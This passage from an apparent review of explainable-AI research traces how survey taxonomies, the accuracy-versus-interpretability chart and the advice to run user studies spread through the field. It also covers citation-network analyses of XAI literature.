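The finer post-hoc categories are better evidence of a review's influence than the three distinctions. Later reviews by Belle and Papantonis, Angelov and colleagues, and Minh and colleagues all include a diagram with the same four categories as the earlier review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. This combination is too odd for four teams to have reached it independently. "Simplification" is not an obvious name for a surrogate model, and "visual" and "local" don't have to be alternatives. The later reviews probably took the combination from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, directly or through another review.

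### Changes in meaning

Some terms stayed in use while their definitions changed. Lipton applied algorithmic transparency to the learning algorithm, and the example was a proof that training will converge. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as understanding the procedure a model uses to generate its output. Their example is a model that gives each new case the same class as the most similar known case, a procedure that is clear but reveals little about training.

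*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for all three forms of transparency but defines the third, algorithmic transparency, in terms of the path from input to output. This definition may come from an intermediate review, or it may equally be a guess from the name, which could easily fit either this meaning or Lipton's. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) stays closer to Lipton's definition and refers to models whose training people can investigate mathematically.

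The boundary between ante-hoc and post-hoc has also moved. The software-engineering review lists random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as inherently interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues treated them as black boxes and devoted part of their survey to methods for explaining them. Both reviews use the same basic distinction, but a reader of the later one could conclude that a random forest needs no explanation.

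Two reviews can classify the same method differently, one as post-hoc and the other as transparent. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that they could reconstruct an image from a network's internal representation of it. Lipton discusses this as post-hoc visualisation, while Guidotti and colleagues list it among transparent designs in their summary table. Lipton's label seems better, since Mahendran and Vedaldi worked with a network that had already been trained.

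### Speith's comparison of eleven papers

By 2021, researchers had so many taxonomies to choose from that the taxonomies needed a review of their own. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and knew of six from 2021 alone. The three standard distinctions were the only overarching features that the papers had in common. Beyond these, Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy:

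| Approach | Basis | Typical categories | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | how a method gets information out of a model | altering inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | 1 |
| Result | what the method produces | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | 1 |
| Conceptual | several separate dimensions | stage, scope, applicability | 5 |
| Mixed | parts of the other three | simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | 4 |

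In the conceptual approach, "stage" means ante-hoc or post-hoc, "scope" means local or global, and "applicability" means model-agnostic or model-specific. Authors can add further dimensions. For example, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) divides methods first by output format (numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture) and then by whether they are model-agnostic or model-specific.

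Speith argued that each approach suits different readers. Someone developing a new method may want to know how existing ones function, while someone choosing a method for an application will care more about the result. A psychologist may be more interested in the result or the output format than in technical dimensions such as stage, scope and applicability. Different taxonomies are therefore reasonable up to a point, but Speith worried that they differed in their main categories as well as their details, and that newcomers would struggle to combine them.

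The agreement on three distinctions is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent papers would be. Speith did not choose the papers systematically, and several are related. Minh and colleagues' taxonomy is largely the same as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues', another of the eleven comes from Guidotti's group, and Speith co-wrote one. The sample still shows that the three distinctions had become normal among people who write taxonomies, but not how often the developers of new methods used them.

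Researchers who proposed prominent schemes did not always keep them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), a follow-up survey by Guidotti's group, classifies methods by the type of explanation they return and the type of data, and no longer mainly by the four problems of 2018. The distinction between local and global survived this change better than the names "outcome explanation" and "model explanation".

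### One method, several labels

Speith also looked up well-known methods in the taxonomies and found that the same method often had different labels. The table gives five examples. A dash means that the review did not classify the method.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | feature importance, by perturbation | surrogate |
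| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | using the model's structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by gradients | local perturbation |
| Counterfactuals | – | local explanation | example-based explanation | – |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |

The disagreement over LIME is partly about names, since "surrogate" and "simplification" mean the same thing here. The rest arises because reviewers describe different parts of the method. LIME builds a surrogate, but its users normally look at the surrogate's coefficients, which are feature scores. Reviewers already disagreed about this in 2018, when Guidotti and colleagues classified LIME under feature importance and Gilpin and colleagues called it a proxy model.

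Reviews differ in how they classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. McDermid and colleagues group DeepLIFT with perturbation methods, which alter the input, and integrated gradients with gradient methods. Samek and Müller group DeepLIFT with methods that use the model's structure, and integrated gradients with perturbation methods. Both classifications are defensible because each method uses the model's structure and more than one input. Integrated gradients takes gradients at a series of altered inputs. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the real input with those on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers.

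Each scheme classifies counterfactual explanations differently. For example, a counterfactual might state that an applicant would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. This is a local explanation because it concerns one decision, but it is also an explanation by example because it describes an imaginary applicant. Belle and Papantonis classified counterfactuals as local explanations but described them in their section on simplification.

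TCAV has two labels that seem unrelated. "Concept model" refers to what the explanation is about, such as stripes. "Meta-explanation" is Samek and Müller's term for combining several explanations into a more general one. TCAV probably got that label because its score summarises many local tests, one for each picture.

In all these cases, the reviewers treated answers to different questions as if they were alternatives. "Local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, "visual" describes how people see it, "feature relevance" describes what it contains, and "simplification" describes how a method produces it. LIME belongs in all four categories because it explains one output by fitting a simpler model, scores the features, and can display the scores as highlighted parts of an image. A diagram with four separate boxes suggests that LIME belongs in only one.

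The same mistake can make some existing methods seem not to exist. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, placed visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. Speith replied that this has no basis because gradient methods are model-specific, usually explain one output, and often display the result as a heat map. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoided this particular error by allowing both categories under model-specific methods.

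Answering the questions separately removes most of the conflict. All five methods in the next table are post-hoc, and their entries follow from how each method works.

| Method | Scope | Access to the model | How it works | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | local | inputs and outputs | alters the input and fits a simple model | a surrogate and feature scores |
| DeepLIFT | local | internal layers | compares activations with those for a reference input | feature scores |
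| Integrated gradients | local | gradients | adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | feature scores |
| Counterfactuals | local | inputs and outputs are enough | searches for a small change that alters the outcome | a changed example |
| TCAV | global | activations and gradients | combines many tests of one concept | a concept score |

Some categories remain uncertain. Vilone and Longo classified SHAP's output as numerical and LIME's as mixed, although Lundberg and Lee had shown that both methods explain an output as a sum of feature scores. Vilone and Longo also classified integrated gradients' output as visual, but the method works on inputs other than images too. These labels describe how people usually present the results and could change with new software.

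### Proposed repairs

Speith suggested three remedies. The first was a combined taxonomy. It starts from stage, scope and applicability and adds separate dimensions for how a method functions, its result, its output format, the type of problem and the type of input data. A method can have more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores.

This solves the problem of false alternatives, but it can still group very different methods together. Speith assigned both counterfactuals and TCAV to feature relevance, but noted that they involve different kinds of features. A counterfactual uses features already in the input, such as income, while TCAV measures the relevance of a user-defined concept. Speith proposed subcategories to separate them. The dimensions also overlap somewhat. Speith listed meta-explanation as a way of functioning but acknowledged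 that one could call it a product.

Speith's second proposal was a searchable database that classifies as many methods as possible on these dimensions. When a taxonomy gives only a handful of examples, readers have to classify every other method themselves, a task on which the reviewers had disagreed. With a database, users could see the classifications and filter them by whatever mattered to them. But someone would have to keep it up to date and decide disputed cases.

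The third proposal was a decision tree for choosing a method. Users would first say whether they already had a model to explain or were designing a new one, and later specify how the explanation should work and what it should produce. A method that served several purposes could appear at the end of several branches. Speith imagined different trees for different uses, including one for applications where lives are at stake and another for researchers outside computer science.

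Sokol and Flach had gone further than Speith in one respect with their 2020 "explainability fact sheets", which describe a method on more than 30 dimensions. The sheets also include intermediate values, such as "cohort" for an explanation that covers a group of cases and so falls between local and global, and "model-class specific" for a method that works on one broad class of models. They are more precise than any short taxonomy, but Speith objected that such a long list no longer gives an overview. They seem better suited to documenting one method than to introducing the field.

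In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and combined their terms into a single taxonomy. The taxonomy helps readers translate between surveys, but it would reduce the number of competing vocabularies only if later authors adopted it instead of writing their own.

### The categories in later work

Later authors do not seem to have adopted these repairs widely. *XAIR* (2023), a review of XAI reviews for software developers, cites Speith's paper but still divides its section on designing explanations into feature importance, white-box models, example-based methods and visual methods. "White-box" refers to the stage, "visual" to the format, and the other two to the result, so the headings repeat the mixture that Speith had criticised. There may have been good reason to keep familiar headings for readers who build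 software.

Researchers also continued to write general surveys. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published by Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues in 2023, had 1,210 Scopus citations by April 2026. The team included Guidotti, Confalonieri and three of Barredo Arrieta's co-authors. This overlap is one reason similar categories can recur across reviews without each review independently supporting them. Mersha, Lam and colleagues still justified their 2024 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by citing a lack of detailed, comprehensive reviews. Guidotti and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2018, and it was easier to defend then.

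The most recent examples keep the older distinctions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, separates intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explanation and then applies Lipton's three forms of transparency. It is useful evidence because it is more a comparison of models than a survey. It limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person could simulate them, and it includes a method that searches for very small trees. This suggests that Lipton's category of simulatability affected the experiment's design, although limiting tree size is an old practice that could have had other reasons.

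Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey covers only local methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, so it needs no taxonomy of the whole field. It still defines its subject by scope and by result, two dimensions that Speith wanted to keep separate. Speith may not have influenced this choice, since both descriptions were in use long before 2022.

These few works suggest that the simple distinctions have lasted better than the attempts to replace or extend them. One likely reason is that an author can label a method "post-hoc, local and model-agnostic" in a few words that most readers will recognise, whereas a 30-item fact sheet takes time to complete and to read. So few works cannot show that nobody adopted the repairs, however, and a database or decision tree might help practitioners without affecting a survey's headings.

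## What researchers did with the reviews' claims and advice

An author can adopt a reviewer's category by writing a few words. Reviewers also repeated factual claims and recommended ways of working, and acting on these takes more work because a researcher may have to build a different kind of model or recruit people for an experiment. There is enough evidence to compare what reviewers wrote with what researchers did in two cases: the claim that more accurate models are harder to understand, and the advice to test explanations on people.

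### The chart of accuracy against explainability

The best-known version of the first claim came from DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), which described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate.

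The next day David Gunning, the programme's manager, showed prospective applicants a chart of this tension, which plotted prediction accuracy against explainability for fifteen kinds of model. The axes have no numbers, and the word "notional" appears beside "explainability" because nobody had measured it. The chart illustrated a problem that DARPA wanted applicants to solve, as the slides also set out the programme's goal of making models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high. When Gunning and Aha published the chart again in 2019, they still called it notional, and they softened the text to say that there "seems to be" a tension.

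Barredo Arrieta and colleagues present the trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency in three different ways in one review. In the introduction, they state that the trade-off exists and cite a 2018 survey by Došilović and colleagues. In their section on the subject, they warn of "myths and misconceptions" and agree with Rudin that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, which they call "perfectly stated". In the same section, they then present a chart inspired by DARPA's, with an added area where XAI methods might improve the trade-off.

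Later in the review they mention the trade-off again, this time citing Gilpin and colleagues, and explain it as a choice between a simple description of a system and an exhaustive one. That is a different trade-off, because a classifier is equally accurate whether its summary runs to ten lines or a thousand, even though the shorter summary leaves out more. The cited passage discusses how much detail an explanation needs and gives no evidence about accuracy.

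Later surveys repeated both the claim and the doubts about it. Saeed and Omlin's survey of surveys, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), includes Rudin's objection and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' answer to it. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) states more simply that black-box models often predict better, which leads to a trade-off. It also credits DARPA with introducing the concept of explainable AI, although DARPA's call cites work on explaining AI systems from as early as 1975.

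### Rudin's objection

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and reproduced DARPA's chart as an example of "blind belief" in that myth. She objected that the chart was not based on data and that it was unclear which algorithms a fair version would compare. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would show little about interpretable models in general.

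Rudin also objected that the chart seems to show several algorithms running once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at the results, find mistakes in the data, correct them and train the model again. A model they can read makes the mistakes easier to find, so interpretability can make the final model more accurate.

Rudin's example was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, records of cables dating back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors and false assumptions. The most accurate models they found were sparse (they used few features).

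A second example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin compared it with three rules produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
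- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake on the short list. If they mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

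However, COMPAS is weak evidence about whether complicated models are more accurate than simple ones. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows only that a secret model is not necessarily more accurate than a public one. Rudin's better evidence is other research on recidivism, which found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending.

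CORELS itself allows for a trade-off. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Suppose that a list of three rules misclassifies 34% of cases and a list of twenty misclassifies 30%. Adding the penalties to the error rates gives 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for the shorter list and 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for the longer one, so CORELS selects the shorter list even though it makes more mistakes on the training data. Rudin claims that on structured data, such as tables of meaningful measurements, favoring shorter lists usually reduces accuracy on new cases little or not at all.

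Rudin partly blamed review articles for the belief in a general trade-off, writing that every recent review and commentary Rudin knew of implied it. According to Rudin, this belief had led many researchers not to attempt an interpretable model. Rudin did not count these researchers and gave two other reasons for their choice: universities were training them in deep learning, and popular software offered little support for interpretable methods. DARPA, however, had made interpretable models one of the three strategies in its call, which cited rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop.

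### When the trade-off holds

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues replied that complex models do tend to be more accurate when the relationship to be learned is complicated, the data cover a wide range of possible cases, and there is enough data to train a complex model. Industrial data often lack that range. For example, sensors on a machine that runs within narrow limits record closely related values, which give a flexible model little extra to learn. This reply is compatible with Rudin's argument, because she denied only that the trade-off is universal.

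The kind of data also matters. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) report that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. They argue that interpretable models can also solve the hardest benchmarks in computer vision, but "interpretable" has a looser meaning for images. In the earlier essay, Rudin had accepted that interpretability is much harder to define for images and claimed only that designers could build in some forms of it. For example, a designer might build a network that displays similar training images as the reason for a label. That network would not meet Lipton's standard of simulatability, because nobody could work through its calculations by hand.

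Large language models are the clearest case in which replacing a black box with an interpretable model would mean losing performance. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where feasible, but acknowledge that there is no known way to make many modern systems, including language models, understandable from the start. For these systems, post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Rudin, a leading critic of the chart, accepts this limit as one of the paper's ten authors.

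The chart is therefore a poor guide to tabular data and a better one to language. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing time and more knowledge of the subject to build. Even where accuracy is equal, researchers may therefore choose a black box to save effort rather than because of a reviewer's claim about accuracy.

Rudin proposed requiring companies that sell black-box models for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stronger version of the rule would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Either rule would require the measurements that DARPA's chart lacked.

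### Advice to test explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper, *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided methods for evaluating explanations into three levels. It is a position paper rather than a survey, but reviewers have often repeated its scheme. The examples below apply the scheme to the lender from the worked example.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
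|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | intended users doing their real task | loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | people doing a simplified task | volunteers read explanations, then predict the model's score for a new applicant |
| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program measures how much the score changes when it removes the features ranked as most important |

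Tests on people cost more than computed scores, but a computed score may not reflect what people find useful. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from the previous five years. In these studies, explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for instance by asking people to predict the model's output. An explanation can therefore convince people without informing them, and a functionally grounded test would not reveal the difference.

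Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, summarized for XAI researchers how people explain things to one another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew several lessons from it. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so a rejected applicant may ask why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. People also prefer causes to probabilities, and they expect to hear the main causes rather than a complete list.

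Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call explanations of the first kind "constrictive", apparently a mistake for Miller's term "contrastive". Any later author who repeats the mistake probably took Miller's ideas from the review rather than from Miller, so it could help to trace the review's influence.

Like the reviewers, a research funder wanted explanations tested on people. In his 2016 slides, Gunning had already proposed measuring users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Gunning and Aha later wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that researchers had to assess explanations by how well they helped people. The programme's experiments were to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, along with users of a standard system that could not produce explanations.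 A researcher who ran a user study may therefore have been meeting a funder's requirement.

### How often researchers tested on people

The number of user studies grew quickly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, including one from 2017, six from 2018, 19 from 2019, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. The rise followed Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, but the whole field was growing too, so the share of XAI papers that included a test on people is more useful than the count. Estimates of that share differ widely.

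| Count | Papers counted | How the researchers identified tests on people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database | searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 matches | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | asked a language model about each paper | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 papers at leading AI conferences | reviewed each paper | about 20% |

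#### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of their 18,254 papers for mentions of human testing and found 253 papers, 16 of which were off topic. Three people scored each paper, and 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people. Among the 109 that had not, some authors argued that a method was explainable by design and needed no test, or compared its output with labels that people had already supplied. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, quotes Suh as having expected a figure of 30% or 40%.

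The search behind *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* was narrower than the title suggests. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The second group does not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a common name for this kind of research. It would also miss an abstract that said only "we tested the explanations with 40 participants".

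Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that failed this search but counted them all as having no human test, so 128 is a minimum. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, found 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to only 7%. That is still low but much closer to the other estimates.

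#### The 11% figure

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They selected papers whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or a related noun, and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep those mainly about explaining models. They then used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers.

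To check the model's accuracy, the researchers picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 (88%), but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample was also spread across all 20 questions, so it provides almost no information about the accuracy of the answers on user studies. Even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare feature. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, those errors would make up almost half of the 11% of papers it reported as having one.

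Such errors affect the broader pattern less. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, about 17% as proposing a new way of measuring explanations, and only 11% as giving a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, roughly five times the share with a user study. Researchers were evaluating their methods, but they mostly tested whether explanations matched the model being explained, not whether people could use them.

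Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has developed methods before deciding what they are for. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving, whereas XAI has no comparably clear sign of progress.

#### Why the figures can all be right

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues published *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* in 2023. According to Suh and colleagues, it found that one in five of the 300 papers it counted tested explanations on users, and one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples their authors had chosen.

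The three figures are consistent because they measure different things. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 XAI papers, 110 include a test on people, but only seven of those mention it in the abstract using the phrase searched for. A search of abstracts would give 0.7%, while reading every paper would give 11%. If 200 of the papers appeared at conferences where such tests were more common, and 40 of those included one, counting only those conferences would give 20%. All three results would be correct, but the first would also depend on how authors word their abstracts.

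The gap between 11% and 20% has several possible causes. Moshkovitz and colleagues included more recent papers, and 19% of theirs concerned mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers often want to understand a network for themselves rather than to help an end user. The language model may also have missed some user studies. Neither figure covers research on human-computer interaction, where Moshkovitz and colleagues say user studies are more common. Wells and Bednarz found user testing in eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, or 32%.

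Roughly 10% to 20% of XAI papers at the main machine-learning conferences probably tested explanations on people. The share across the whole field is uncertain, but probably well above 0.7%.

### The quality of the tests

Researchers can follow the advice to test explanations on people and still provide little evidence. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers with user studies lacked the details needed to repeat the study, did not discuss its limitations and did not compare the explanation with a baseline. Most of the studies also took place in conditions unlike those in which people would use the system.

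Few of the studies used placebo explanations, such as randomly highlighted words, which look like real explanations but contain no information about the model. Without a placebo, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the content of an explanation or were merely reassured to receive one.

Suh and colleagues saw similar problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Some just asked participants whether an output was explainable, or compared a new method with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors. Yes-or-no answers about explainability are especially weak evidence because, as Rong and colleagues found, people's sense of understanding can improve when their actual understanding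 does not.

These faults also affect the case for interpretable models. Some researchers whose papers failed Suh and colleagues' test had developed a model with subject experts, as Rudin recommends, but never checked whether those experts or anyone else understood it. A short list of rules is easier to read than a neural network, but researchers still have to test whether a judge or doctor would use it correctly.

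### Being cited and being followed

Suh and colleagues made a small, direct check of whether papers that cited the advice also followed it. They looked for citations of *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, a 2017 workshop paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg that is separate from Miller's 2019 review. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found that four cited relevant social science, one built a model on it and none tested anything on people.

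Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited the workshop paper. Six of the 11 (55%) tested their explanations on people, almost the same share as among all the on-topic papers (54%). Suh and colleagues take this as a sign that even authors who point to the need for human tests often fail to run them.

The five papers show that authors could cite the advice without following it, but they don't show that the advice had no effect, because with only 11 papers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. All 253 papers also mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, so the comparison leaves out authors who never considered it. The comparison covers only the workshop paper, so it provides no evidence about readers of Miller's longer, later review.

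Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper shows the difference more clearly. Reviews repeated its definition of interpretability, and Suh and colleagues also quote it. Rong and colleagues say its three levels of evaluation became a popular taxonomy. Yet most XAI papers at the main machine-learning conferences still included no test at either of the two levels that involve people. An author may have cited the paper only because they needed a definition.

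Rudin's objection had a similar reception. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues praised it and relayed guidelines that recommend trying interpretable models first. But they also kept a version of the chart that Rudin had criticised, and much of their review covers ways to explain models that are already opaque. They had some reason for this emphasis, since a survey has to cover existing research, and most of the recent work concerned deep learning.

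In both cases, the parts that spread most easily were those that authors could reuse in their own writing, such as a definition, a set of levels or a chart. Recommendations that required new experiments or different models spread less. One plausible reason is the time, money and effort they required. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can be hard to build. Some authors may also have had good reason not to follow the advice. Suh and colleagues accept that a test on ordinary users may be unnecessary when scientists use an explanation to discover something that other experts can check directly.

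Citation counts alone would not show this difference. Suh and colleagues report that the 2017 workshop paper gained about 15 citations between 2018 and 2019 and about 100 between 2023 and 2024. To learn whether testing increased too, researchers would need to apply the same search rule to every year and read the full papers, including those whose abstracts don't mention people.

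## Where citations flow and stop within XAI

XAI's citation network, a graph that links each paper to the papers it cites, can show how ideas spread through the field. Several teams have mapped parts of this network since 2018. Their maps show which papers most of the field relies on and which groups of researchers seldom cite one another.

### The most-cited papers

Jacovi ranked the computer-science papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most often. The shares below are percentages of all citations from those XAI papers to computer-science papers.

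| Subject of the cited paper | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.4% |
| SHAP | 1.0% |
| Saliency maps from gradients | 0.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6% |
| Visualising the layers of an image classifier | 0.5% |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation | 0.5% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.5% |
| Miller's review of how people explain things | 0.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.4% |

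Seven of the ten papers introduced attribution methods. The paper on visualising layers also includes a kind of attribution map, but it is the only one mainly about what a network represents internally. The papers by Miller and by Doshi-Velez and Kim set out what researchers should aim for and offered no new method.

None of the surveys that proposed taxonomies is on the list, so none attracted as many citations as the leading methods did. Age explains part of this. When Jacovi collected the data in December 2022, LIME had been available for almost seven years and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' review for about three. The search engine that supplied the data may also have left out a survey by mislabelling its subject. It classed TCAV as mathematics, which may have kept that paper off the computer-science list.

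The ten papers together received only about 6.5% of the citations, so XAI researchers share a few standard references but spread most of their citations across many other papers. Researchers outside computer science favour different papers. The computer science XAI papers they cite most include a method for finding influential observations in linear regression and several studies of variable importance in random forests. Their top ten includes a later paper that adapts SHAP to decision trees, but neither LIME nor SHAP itself.

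### Citations to other fields

Jacovi also recorded which papers from other fields these computer scientists cite. For each field, the next table gives the share of citations that went to the most-cited paper and to the ten most-cited papers together.

| Field | Most-cited paper | Ten most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.4% | about 80% |
| Philosophy | 6.4% | 32% |
| Psychology | 1.0% | about 7% |
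| Computer science | 1.4% | about 6.5% |

The law paper that received 44.4% of the citations was *Accountable Algorithms*. All the percentages on the law list are close to multiples of one fifty-fourth, so the total may have been as low as 54 citations, 24 of them to this paper. One popular paper can easily dominate such a small total, so the 44.4% reflects how rarely computer scientists cite legal research as much as how narrowly they choose it.

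Psychology looks different, since computer scientists cite papers across it about as widely as across their own field. But some of that breadth comes from mislabelling. Two of the ten leading papers labelled as psychology are technical studies of attribution methods, including *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

XAI papers in computer science cite XAI papers in psychology more often than the psychology papers cite them. But medical XAI papers cite computer science papers more often than they are cited in return, perhaps because medical researchers mostly apply methods that computer scientists developed.

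Even researchers who test explanations on people make little use of psychology. Rong and colleagues examined the reference lists of the 97 user studies they reviewed and found that LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and European data-protection law were prominent, while only a few references were about cognition. The researchers who ran these studies had followed the advice to do so, but mostly without using the research on human understanding that Miller had summarised.

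### Measuring citations between research areas

A June 2024 network analysis of 20,604 papers and the 306,668 citations connecting them examined whether research areas exchange ideas, which lists of popular papers do not show. Two researchers built a network for each year from that year's papers and all earlier ones. They searched each network for communities, which are groups of papers that cite similar sources and are cited by similar papers. By following these communities from year to year, they could see research areas form, grow and fade.

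To measure the traffic between two areas, they used an interaction probability:

p = citations from A to B ÷ (number of papers in A × number of papers in B)

The denominator is the number of ways to pair a paper in A with a paper in B, so p is the chance that a randomly chosen paper in A cites a randomly chosen paper in B. For example, if area A has 100 papers, area B has 50, and there are 100 citations from A to B, then p = 100 ÷ (100 × 50) = 2%.

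For comparison, the same calculation for the whole network gives 306,668 ÷ 20,604², or about 0.07%. Two areas with an interaction probability of 2% would be almost 28 times as closely linked as an average pair of papers.

Dividing by the sizes of both areas prevents large areas from seeming well connected just because they contain many papers, but it can also make them seem neglected. In the example, each paper in A cites one paper in B on average. If B had 500 papers instead of 50 and this average stayed the same, p would fall to 0.2%. Reference lists do not grow in proportion to the literature, so a fair comparison needs areas of similar size.

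The measure also depends on which group is citing the other. Papers in B might make only ten citations to A, which would give 0.2% from B to A. The difference may only mean that B is older, because papers can rarely cite work that does not exist yet.

### Weak ties and missing links

The 2024 analysis found only limited citation between current XAI topics and the older work the field builds on, and the amount varied by topic. Some application areas were isolated from the rest of the network. There were also gaps between related areas, including those on counterfactual and contrastive explanation.

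Two areas may have a low interaction probability simply because their subjects differ, as with research on explaining brain scans and research on explaining loan decisions, so a low probability alone does not indicate a gap. The two researchers therefore used a regression, a formula fitted to all the pairs of areas, to estimate how much citation to expect between any two. They treated a pair as a possible gap if it exchanged far fewer citations than the formula predicted.

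Suppose the prediction rises with the similarity of two areas' subjects, and one area has 200 papers on counterfactual explanation while the other has 100 on contrastive explanation. That makes 20,000 possible pairs of papers. The formula predicts an interaction probability of 0.5%, or 100 citations, but the papers contain only 20. The error is −0.4 percentage points, or 80 fewer citations than predicted.

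The subjects in this example are close, since a counterfactual about a higher income is one way to answer a rejected applicant's contrastive question. The philosophy paper that computer scientists cite most in Jacovi's data is *Contrastive Explanation*, so some of them know the philosophical background. But an error in a regression is only a reason to look more closely, because the areas might use the same words for different problems, or one might be too new for the other to have noticed it.

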